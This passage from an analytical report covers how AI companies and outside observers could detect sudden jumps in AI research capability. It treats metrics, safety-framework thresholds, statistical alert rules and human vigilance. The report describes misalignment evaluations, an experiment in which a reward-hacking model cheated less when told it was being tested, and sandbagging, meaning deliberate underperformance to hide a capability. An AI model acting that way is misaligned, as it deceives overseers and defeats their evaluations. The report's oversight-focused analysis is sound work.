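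The most likely explanation is a mixture, and nobody can work out the proportions from the published number. Anthropic could estimate them much more closely. Giving Opus 4.6 a sample of July's tasks would show how many of them staff could have delegated in February. Using one fixed version of the grader to rate the records from both months would remove any difference in grading. Tracking every level of AI involvement at once would also help. By August, more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, so that share had little room to rise, while the share of fully autonomous work was still zero.

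### Which numbers would move first

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for automated AI research and describe the first two in the table below as leading indicators. The table lists the others according to what has to happen at the company before each metric can change.

| Metric | What the company records | When a jump would show |
|---|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | At the next test |
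| Comparison trials | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | At the next trial |
| Misalignment evaluations | How often a model cheats, deceives or sabotages | At the next test, if behavior changes too |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage that the company's monitoring catches | At the next exercise |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without approval | When managers extend trust |
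| Researchers' time | Hours spent on writing code, reviewing AI output and so on | Weeks |
| Use of computing power | Shares for training, experiments and running models internally | Weeks |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by agents to undermine research | Weeks, if anyone detects them |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to choices such as launching a training run | At the next big decision |
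| Staff surveys | Self-reported use and speed-up | At the next survey |
| Compute efficiency | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Months |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-written work, and when people found them | Months |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Months to years |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Years, possibly in the wrong direction |

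Headcount can rise as AI automates more research, because people become more valuable while AI can do most of a project but not all of it. A company close to full automation might therefore be hiring quickly.

The metrics are more informative in pairs. If test scores jump and activity stays flat, the company probably has a capability that its staff haven't started to use, and this is the best time to act. If activity jumps and scores stay flat, staff may just be starting to use abilities the model already had. But the tests may also be too easy to show further improvement, so someone should check for that before dismissing the alert.

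### Thresholds that need months of evidence

Companies tend to define their thresholds for automated research in terms of speed, which takes the longest of these things to measure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, gives two ways for a model to reach the "critical" level for self-improvement. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks instead of twenty), sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the company will have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace, and trained about three new generations, before a model meets the lagging criterion.

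Anthropic's threshold is reached when automation has doubled the pace of progress compared with the time before AI sped it up. The company calls this a potential early warning of a much more extreme danger, an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic believes it has not reached the threshold but is less confident of this than before. METR's October assessment cannot settle whether it has, because much of the private evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it.

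The delay is easiest to calculate for a proposal from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) considers research dangerous once AI makes software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. To get a warning before then, the company would measure progress every two months and pause if it saw three years' worth in eighteen months, or one year's worth in six months if AI was very likely the cause.

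Suppose research runs at its old speed and then suddenly accelerates. The table shows how long the faster research would continue before each rule was met.

| Speed after the change | Three years' progress in 18 months | One year's progress in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 9 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 4½ months | 6 weeks |
| 10 times | 2 months | 3 weeks |

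If research suddenly tripled in speed, the long rule would give its early warning nine months after the danger began, and measuring every two months could add up to two more. The long window makes a lucky streak less likely to set off the alarm. Forethought recognizes that its first warning sign fails when the acceleration is sudden, so it adds a second one, a capability test. The test might consist of ten research tasks that a model has to do alone. It doesn't need to estimate the speed-up, as long as it is implausible that a model could fail the test and still triple the pace of research. Anthropic uses CoBench in a similar way, and thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

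Whether progress looks unusual also depends on the baseline. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be on the expected trendline, and the later Fable 5.1's contribution to the company's research to be in line with current trends. If a company redraws its trendline after every model, a change in slope gradually becomes part of the trend, and each new model will look normal. OpenAI's and Forethought's criteria avoid this by comparing progress with fixed years in the past.

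*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many of their thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on committing to look for risks that weren't already on their lists. Monitors can't set alerts for limits the company hasn't defined or abilities it hasn't thought to test.

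### Saturated tests, weak setups and suspicious models

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. Chan and colleagues mention that Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's computer-security evaluations. According to The Decoder, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A model with a 100-hour horizon might have received the same result.

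When its tests saturate, a company has to rely on weaker evidence. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated by its February risk report, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR still recommends that companies run surveys, which are cheap and can cover work that no benchmark includes. But an AI company would be unwise to use one as its main way to detect a fast change.

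Weak elicitation also makes readings too low. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance out of it, with suitable tools, good prompts and enough computing time. If testers do this badly but consistently, they may still see a jump, though they will underestimate how close the model is to a threshold. If they improve the setup halfway through the year, scores will jump even if the models have not improved. Staff can check whether a jump is real by running the previous model again with the new setup, if the company has kept that model and budgeted for the extra run. Leaked answers make readings too high. Many benchmark tasks come from public websites and papers, so a model may score well because it saw the solutions in training.

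A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks for reward. The researchers then gave it coding problems and told it they were evaluating whether it would cheat. It cheated significantly less than without the warning, and often reasoned that the testers wanted it not to cheat. The warning made no significant difference to the version without that training.

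That experiment concerned conduct rather than ability. To hide a capability jump, a model would have to do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz expects that a company would eventually catch a model that did this consciously, but is less confident that it would catch one that isn't motivated to try. Much of the evidence would come from the model's written reasoning, which may become harder to monitor. The company can also compare test scores with success on real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. If agents do much better at their daily tasks than at similar test tasks, the company should investigate.

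### How often to test

Even a perfect test gives no information between runs. If a jump is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests, the wait for the next one will be half the interval on average, so

**average delay = half the testing interval + time to run the test + time to review the results.**

With one day to run the tests and one day to review them, as in the earlier example, the delays would be:

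| Testing interval | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93 days | 184 days |
| 1 month | 17 days | 32 days |
| 1 week | 5½ days | 9 days |
| 1 day | 2½ days | 3 days |

Six months is a plausible interval between full assessments. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for one when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic now also reviews a model before wide use inside the company, which is a better time to test for a sudden jump in capability. But that review is short, and most or all of its evidence comes from older checkpoints, so staff may approve a model partly on the scores of a weaker one.

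The company in the running example needed another five and a half days to diagnose a jump, decide what to do and halt the runs. It would therefore act an average of eleven days after a jump with weekly testing, and eight days after with daily testing. If progress were three times as fast as today, the company would have about nine days before a new model went into wide internal use, so daily testing would usually be fast enough and weekly testing usually would not. At ten times today's pace, it would have two or three days, and more frequent tests would not be enough because the response alone takes longer than that.

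Daily testing also limits what a company can test. Owen and Bye's single research project used 3,000 GPU-hours per model, and a test that measures week-long tasks may take days. A practical schedule would be to run a small set of well-matched tasks on every checkpoint and after every change of tools, and to save larger and longer tests for when scores on the small set change. Those scores will be noisier, however, and if a jump is too small to stand out in one run, each extra run staff need to be convinced of it delays detection by another full testing interval.

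## Telling a jump from noise

Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for each score on its index, which roughly shows how much scores vary by chance. For recent top models, the range extends about three points either way. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about two points, so two scores in three fall within two points of the model's true level, and 19 in 20 within four. The index rises by about a quarter of a point a week, so the noise in one weekly test is about seven times the week's progress.

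With that much noise, lowering the limit on any alert rule catches jumps sooner but also causes more false alarms. Some rules achieve a better tradeoff between delay and false alarms than others using the same scores.

### One score at a time

The oldest such rule is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s for factory production. The chart plots each measurement against its expected value and flags any that falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations above or below that value. For a rising index, the expected value is the trend line. If the noise has a standard deviation of two points, the upper limit is six points above the trend line.

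Two averages describe how well a rule works. The average run length to a false alarm is the average number of tests before the first false alarm if nothing has changed. The average delay is the average number of tests from a real change to the alert. According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software company SigmaXL, a chart with upper and lower limits gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations. A company that only looks for rises can ignore the lower limit, which reduces false alarms to one in 741 observations, or one in 14 years of weekly tests. The wait for a false alarm varies a lot around the average. When SigmaXL simulated a rule with an average of 370 tests, half of the false alarms came within 255.

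Suppose the company's AI becomes five points more capable overnight. Its scores now average five points above the trend, so 31% of them exceed the six-point limit and the jump takes an average of 3.2 tests to detect. Lowering the limit to four points raises that share to 69% and cuts the average delay to 1.4 tests, but it also produces a false alarm about every 44 tests, or every ten months.

### Adding up small surprises

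A control chart judges each score alone. Three scores in a row that are four points above the trend would be strong evidence of a jump, yet none of them would pass a six-point limit. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a rule that adds up such surprises, the cumulative sum:

**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alert when S(t) exceeds h.**

Here x(t) is how far the latest score is above the trend. Subtracting the allowance k at each step keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The sum can't fall below zero, because otherwise a run of low scores would build up a deficit that could hide a later jump. The limit h sets how large the sum must get to raise an alert.

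The best k is half the size of the shift the company wants to catch, so for a five-point step, k is 2.5. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, that this choice gives the shortest detection delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate. The table shows five invented weekly scores, with h set at 4 and the step just before the fourth test.

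| Week | Score above trend, x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | +3.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | +4.5 | +2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | +5.5 | +3.0 | 5.5 (alert) |

The cumulative sum raises an alert at the second test after the step, although neither score exceeds the control chart's limit of six. The next table compares the average results of four rules for steps of five points and two points.

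| Rule | Tests to a false alarm | Delay, 5-point step | Delay, 2-point step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score 4 points above trend | 44 | 1.4 | 6 |
| One score 6 points above trend | 741 | 3.2 | 44 |
| Cumulative sum, k = 2.5, h = 4 | about 750 | 2.2 | 18 |
| Cumulative sum, k = 1, h = 10 | about 930 | 3.1 | 10 |

The first cumulative sum gives false alarms about as rarely as the six-point limit and detects the five-point step a week sooner. The second, which has the right k for a two-point step, detects that step in 10 weeks, compared with 44 for the six-point limit. Raising h also adds fairly little delay. With k at 1, raising it from 8 to 10 delays detection of the two-point step by only two weeks and cuts false alarms by nearly two-thirds.

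### When the trend gets steeper

A slope change is harder to detect than a step because scores barely depart from the trend at first. How long detection takes depends on the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate. The average of n tests has a standard error of 2/√n points. A five-point step is therefore 2.5 standard errors above the trend after one test and 3.5 after two, so it shows in one or two tests.

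For a slope change, suppose that the company knows the old trend exactly and that progress speeds up in week 0. After t weeks the true score is d × t points above the old line, where d is the extra progress per week. An analyst estimates d by fitting a line through the starting point. With noise σ and n weekly tests, the standard error of that estimate is

**σ / √(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ σ × √(3/n³).**

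The squares appear because later tests are further from the starting point and so carry more information about the slope. If the analyst wants three standard errors before raising an alert, then d must equal 3σ × √(3/n³). Solving for n gives

**n ≈ 3 × (σ/d)^(2/3).**

If progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, d is 14/52, or 0.27 points a week, and n is about 11 weeks. If progress becomes eight times as fast, d is 1.9 points a week and n is about 3 weeks.

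| Speed of progress | Points per year | Weeks to three standard errors | Total points gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 28 | 11 | 5.9 |
| 3 times | 42 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 8 times | 112 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 140 | 3 | 8.1 |

Whether progress speeds up twofold or eightfold, the model gains about six points before the company can detect the change. Six points is about five months of progress at the normal rate. The company detects a larger speedup sooner, but the model also gains more each week until then, so the two effects nearly cancel. At the normal rate, the model would have gained about three of the six points in the same time in the twofold case, and less than one in the eightfold case.

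The deadlines calculated earlier assumed that the best model was 3.5 points below a dangerous ability when the jump began. If a company gains six points before it detects the acceleration, its best model will already have passed that level at any of the speeds in the table. The company has a better chance of acting before the next model is finished. At ten times the present pace, with a one-month development cycle, it would need about four weeks, just inside the deadline: three weeks of waiting, two days to run and review the test, and five and a half days to respond.

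Real analysts also do worse than the formula predicts because they don't know when the acceleration began. If they fit a line to the new scores without fixing its starting point, the standard error doubles, and detection takes about 18 weeks for a doubling and 5 for an eightfold rise. A cumulative sum avoids some of this delay because it doesn't require a known start date. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, the manual for another statistics program, recommends the method for gradual drift as well as small shifts. With k at 1 and a false alarm every 14 years, a cumulative sum would detect the doubling in roughly 11 weeks.

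No one knows the old trend exactly, either. The top of Epoch's 90% range for the next record model was 5 points above the trend line in June 2026, when its fitted data end, and would be 6.4 points above it by January 2027. A company that sets its alert limit this way will have to move the limit further above the trend line the longer it extrapolates.

Outsiders who rely on public releases wait even longer. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model took first place on Epoch's index about every seven or eight weeks. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 22 weeks to notice a doubling, and the index would rise 12 points in that time.

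### Accelerations in simulated data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, reports the most direct test of whether a capability index can reveal an acceleration. Ho and colleagues simulated a history of AI progress in which they knew exactly when capability sped up, generated benchmark scores from it, and checked how soon their method detected the change from the scores alone.

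In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years. Capability rises at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and then at a faster constant rate, while the difficulty of the 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores too close to 0% or 100% to be informative. The method then estimates every model's capability and fits two connected straight lines to the best models, with the break at the date that gives the best fit. If the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeds a threshold, the method reports an acceleration.

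Ho and colleagues varied the size of the acceleration (two, four or eight times), the amount of noise (from half to four times a baseline level), and whether all models sped up or only a quarter of them. With baseline noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months, close to the 11 weeks in the worked example.

Noise affected detection time most. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The formula for a known trend predicts a factor of 4, because the delay grows with σ^(2/3) and 8^(2/3) is 4. The agreement may be partly luck, since the simulated method also had to estimate the trend and the break. The method detected the jump 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

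The size of the acceleration made little difference to how soon the method detected it, which Ho and colleagues call surprising. The method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. In the worked example, by contrast, raising the acceleration from twofold to eightfold cut the detection delay from 11 weeks to 3.

Much of the difference probably lies in the alert rule. The worked example counts standard errors, so a large acceleration stands out after a few tests while a small one needs more data. In the simulated method, the alert depends only on the ratio of two slopes, however uncertain they are. Soon after a break, the second slope is estimated from a handful of models and is mostly noise. One or two lucky scores can push the ratio over the threshold, so small accelerations get flagged early by chance. There is a limit to how early the method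 can flag large ones, because it must also locate the break, which takes several new models. An eightfold acceleration may also make the models too capable for the benchmarks, whose difficulty rises at the old rate, leaving fewer usable scores.

The false positives support this explanation. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration, the method still flagged one in 38% of them on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. The delay of two to three months is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that finds an acceleration in more than a third of histories without one will also find many real ones quickly by luck. A stricter rule would take longer. Ho and colleagues describe their method as fairly ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. They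 suggest that methods from sequential testing, which include the cumulative sum, might do better.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on real models. It placed a break in April 2024, when progress went from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's own scale, or from roughly 8 to 16 points a year on Epoch's. This was the clearest acceleration in the record, but it would not have set off the alert, because progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 and their threshold was 2.

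They found the break in late 2025, more than a year and a half after it happened. A separate analysis by Epoch AI shows that its size and date were still uncertain by then. Epoch fitted two lines to the 17 models that had held the record in four years of data up to December 2025. In the best fit, progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on April 8, 2024. But the 90% range for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. With 20 months of data after the best-fit date, Epoch could say with some confidence that progress had sped up, but could only date the change to within a year and a half.

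The event may not have been a pure slope change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted scores that weren't used to fit it. The best overall used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. It showed a sudden gain when reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. In the terms used here, that is a step followed by a slope change. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well.

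*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) interprets the same period in the opposite way. It treats progress as two surges that each level off, one from base models and a later one from reasoning, and predicts a plateau soon unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs. The plateau had not appeared on Epoch's index by November 2026, when the record score was above the straight trend line. Still, someone watching the chart in 2024 could not have told a surge from a lasting acceleration, because the two look alike while they are under way.

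The same ambiguity arose in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, when Anthropic applied the test to its own models. Anthropic splits the trend in its internal index at an earlier model and divides the slope after the split by the slope before it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the split at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Other splits give ratios of up to 4.28, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the document that Anthropic published with the model. With a threshold of 2, the choice of split alone would decide whether there was an alert. A late split leaves very few models after it, so one exceptional model can produce a high ratio even if the rate of progress hasn't changed.

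Whether Mythos looked like a jump also depended on the index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's public index. On Anthropic's index, it was 5.8 points above the earlier trend. A human monitor watching both would have seen a jump on only one. Anthropic's index includes many internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, and the company may be measuring a real gain that the public tests miss.

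### How many flags are real

Accelerations are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber real flags, as they did for the monitor who reviewed 1,000 checkpoints. Suppose that the chance of a real acceleration in any one period of observation is 5%, and that the rule catches 90% of them. Suppose also that it flags 38% of the periods without one, as the simulated method did on average. By Bayes' rule,

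**share of flags that are real = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.38) ≈ 0.11.**

In 1,000 such periods there would be 50 accelerations, and the rule would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 361 of the other 950 periods. Only 45 of the 406 flags, or 11%, would be correct, and staff would learn that most flags are false alarms. In the running example, diagnosis takes three days, so staff would spend about 27 days on diagnosis for every acceleration they found, 24 of them on false alarms.

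The 5% and the 90% are assumptions, and the share of flags that are real depends heavily on the 5%. If the chance of an acceleration were 20%, which is not absurd for a company that is rapidly automating its research, 37% of flags would be real. The false positive rate matters as much. At 14%, the lowest rate in the simulations, a quarter of flags would be real even with the 5% prior. The rate would have to fall below 5% for half of them to be real.

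Four years of data would not be enough to convince a sceptic that progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch calculated a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of the acceleration, meaning that the scores were 5.7 times as likely if the trend had changed as if it had not. Someone who started at even odds that it had changed would end up 85% confident, but someone who started at 5% would reach only 23%.

### What shortens the delay

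Testing more often works well for detecting steps. If one score is suspiciously high, staff can run the test three more times the same day instead of waiting for the next scheduled test. Averaging the four scores cuts the standard error from two points to one, so a five-point step equals five standard errors. The delay depends mainly on how long the test takes to run.

Extra tests help much less with detecting a change in slope. The delay falls with the cube root of the number of tests, so halving the delay takes eight times as many tests. The table applies the formula to a doubling in the rate of progress.

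| Testing | Weeks to three standard errors |
|---|---|
| Weekly, noise of 2 points | 11 |
| Daily | 6 |
| Weekly, noise of 1 point | 7 |
| Weekly, three independent measures | 8 |
| Daily, noise of 1 point, three independent measures | 2½ |

Even the last row needs two and a half weeks, although it has 21 times as many scores as the first and each is half as noisy. All of these figures also assume that the scores' errors are independent, but a company that runs the same benchmarks every day will repeat some of the same errors. If a new model is unusually good at the kinds of task in the test, rerunning the test will give the same inflated result, and the average will look more certain than it is.

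Using more tasks, and tasks closer to the model's level, reduces the noise from luck on individual questions. To reduce the noise from the choice of tasks, the company needs different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked how much that choice matters by fitting their index 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out. The estimated rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included. This range is wide, but much narrower than the gap between the normal rate of progress and double that rate.

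Using several measures helps most when their errors have different causes. If a flag from one measure has an 11% chance of being real, a flag from a second, independent measure can raise that chance to 69%. This assumes that the second measure also catches 90% of accelerations and has a false positive rate of 5%. If the two measures use mostly the same benchmarks, agreement between them adds little. If shared errors account for half of the variance in each measure, averaging cannot cut the 11-week delay below about nine weeks, however many measures are used.

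Measures of AI capability tend to share errors in this way. Epoch found strong evidence of the 2024 acceleration in three of four measures: its index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. But all three lean toward programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, WeirdML, tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts at each and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its scores best, so it showed no clear acceleration. The acceleration may have been narrower than the other three measures suggest, or WeirdML may have missed it because it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

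Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms if each has its own alert. One chart with a six-point limit gives a false alarm every 14 years of weekly tests, but twenty independent charts would give one about every 37 weeks. Requiring alarms on two charts at the same time would remove most of these, but would miss a jump that shows on only one. Since a jump in automated research could well begin in a narrow skill, a sensible compromise is to test further after an alarm on one measure, but to call it an acceleration only after alarms on at least two.

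Other records can help find the cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes checking whether benchmarks of AI research have sped up along with the general index, and whether the company has changed how much computing power it uses for training and experiments. If computing power rose sharply at the same time, that alone may explain the break. A new model can't have sped up the research that produced it, so its score doesn't show how much it will speed up the next round. Anthropic concluded that human research had produced the gains in Mythos Preview, but even if correct, this left open how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that faster progress may call for extra safeguards whatever its cause, since the risks from computer hacking or biological weapons rise with capability. A company that has confirmed an acceleration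 may therefore have reason to act before it knows the cause.

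## How well people watch for rare events

A statistical rule can raise a flag, but somebody still has to notice the flag and take it seriously. Staff also do a lot of monitoring without such a rule, such as reading agents' transcripts or watching a dashboard. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. They call it vigilance, which means staying ready to detect signals that come rarely and at unpredictable times.

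### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared on their screens as small blips. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book about tank crews and similar teams, reports that the observers missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, even though they were well trained and highly motivated. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

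Mackworth built a deliberately dull imitation of the job. Each volunteer sat alone and watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the volunteer had to press a key. It made twelve double jumps each half hour, or about one in every 150 movements. All twelve came within twenty minutes and were followed by a quiet spell, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reported how people did over a two-hour watch.

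| Half hour | Double jumps detected |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 74% |
| Third | 73% |
| Fourth | 72% |

Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Across many later experiments, performance stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop came in the first 15. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the drop was small when the signal didn't move. He thought the evidence was weak because most volunteers had hardly practiced and many experimenters averaged their results over blocks of up to half an hour, which hid the period when performance changed fastest.

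*Perception and Communication* (Broadbent, 1958) describes the remedies Mackworth tried. When two people took alternate half hours, their performance stayed roughly constant. On the figures above, that would cut the share of missed signals from 24% to 16%, but it would require a second person. A telephone call after an hour, asking the volunteer to do even better, restored full performance for about another half hour. Telling people over a loudspeaker whether they had caught or missed each signal prevented the decline for the whole two hours, and so did benzedrine, an amphetamine. Telling people in advance to be especially alert at certain times made no difference.

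The duration of the signal also mattered. In one experiment that Broadbent reviews, people watched a series of circles for an occasional odd-sized one. Their performance declined when each circle stayed up for one second, but not when it stayed up for more than two. In another, people watched twenty dials, and a dangerous reading remained until somebody responded to it. They responded as quickly at the end of the session as at the beginning. A person whose attention drifts for a few seconds will miss a double jump that happens in that time, but will probably still find a warning that stays on the screen.

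### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

A person who detects fewer signals may have lost sensitivity, adopted a stricter criterion for reporting them, or stopped looking for a while (a lapse). Slower displays might help with lost sensitivity but would do little for someone who sees the signal and decides not to report it.

Psychologists disagreed about this from the start. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, cites two papers from 1963 with different findings. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. Sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. It did not fall when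 everything needed for the comparison was present at once.

See and colleagues tested Parasuraman's rule in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Between the first and last part of each watch, sensitivity fell by an average of 0.73 times the random variation in the scores, with a median of 0.55. It fell in the great majority of conditions, so the loss was much more common than the rule suggested.

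The effect of event rate depended on the task. When people judged brightness or loudness against a remembered standard, the predicted loss grew from almost nothing at the slowest rate to about 1.0 at the fastest, one event per second. When they judged letters or digits with nothing to remember, it grew from almost nothing to about 0.5. The loss shrank slightly as events came faster when people judged brightness or loudness with nothing to remember, or letters or digits against a remembered standard. Putting last month's scores next to this month's on a dashboard is sensible, since nobody then has to remember them, but the meta-analysis gives only mixed support for it when the material is text and numbers.

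In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that many of these losses were not real. Volunteers in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, and a count that is already near zero can't fall much further. Suppose that an observer's true sensitivity, d′, is 4 throughout a watch, but that the observer becomes more cautious and the hit rate falls from 84% to 73%. With 200 ordinary events in each period, the observer will probably make no false alarms in either. Since the formula for d′ doesn't work with a rate of zero, the analyst counts half a false alarm both times, a rate of 0.25%. That gives

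**d′ at the start = 1.0 + 2.8 = 3.8, and d′ at the end = 0.6 + 2.8 = 3.4.**

People can seem to get worse at telling targets from other items (their sensitivity) when only their willingness to report a target (their criterion) has changed. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot names of four-legged creatures in a stream of words. Some people also saw decoys, the names of creatures without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers analyzed only the targets and decoys, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the shift in criterion remained.

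A newer method separates all three causes by varying signal strength. If people have lost sensitivity, their detection rate rises less steeply as the signal gets stronger. If they have become more cautious, they need a stronger signal to reach any given detection rate. If their attention lapses, they miss even some obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found all three changes with this method. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reports that later studies found good evidence only for caution and lapses. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artifacts but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all. The safest assumption for someone running a monitoring team is that a tired monitor will miss some obvious signals and hesitate over doubtful ones, whether or not sensitivity also falls.

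### What fades, and what a break restores

One explanation for the decrement is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. If so, monitors need short shifts and real rest, and a break spent on other demanding work would help little. The volunteers' recovery after the telephone call is hard to explain this way, because they had not rested. *Recent theoretical, neural, and clinical advances in sustained attention research* (Fortenbaugh, DeGutis and Esterman, 2017) describes a similar case. People's accuracy fell over two hours of a tiring memory task, then returned to its earlier level after the researchers told them they could go home sooner if they did well.

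According to the underload theory, monitoring is too monotonous to hold anyone's attention. If so, adding variety or a second task should help. However, people find vigilance tasks stressful and effortful, which is hard to explain if the work demands too little of them. A second task can also make performance worse. Shalev notes that in Mackworth's experiment, people who had to listen for the telephone while watching the clock did worse overall, although they improved when it rang.

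More recent theories start from mind-wandering. In one, people's total attention stays the same, but their control over it weakens and more of it drifts to their own thoughts. In another, the value of doing something else rises until staying on the task no longer seems worth the effort. Both imply that people could keep paying attention given a strong enough reason, and experiments with money partly support this. Small payments throughout a session made people more accurate but didn't stop the decline. Fortenbaugh and colleagues report that an $18 prize held back until the end of a ten-minute session did stop it. Ten minutes is much shorter than a shift, though, and it would be difficult to keep monitors in suspense about a reward for months.

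All three theories support short spells of watching. They differ mainly on what people should do during the breaks, which may not need to be long. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a thirty-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain every case, but half-hour turns, with different work in between and regular feedback on planted signals, would be reasonable under all three.

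### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. The best-known demonstration is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). Volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of other objects, a rough imitation of airport luggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

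People miss rare targets partly because they search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything. But some misses may happen because people press the wrong button. When Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in 2007 and let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. The volunteers had pressed "no" so many times that they sometimes pressed it again just as they saw the target. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with an experiment that used more realistic luggage displays, and people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. So a confirmation button would prevent some misses but probably not most of them in a difficult search.

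The effect also occurs in hospitals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12%.

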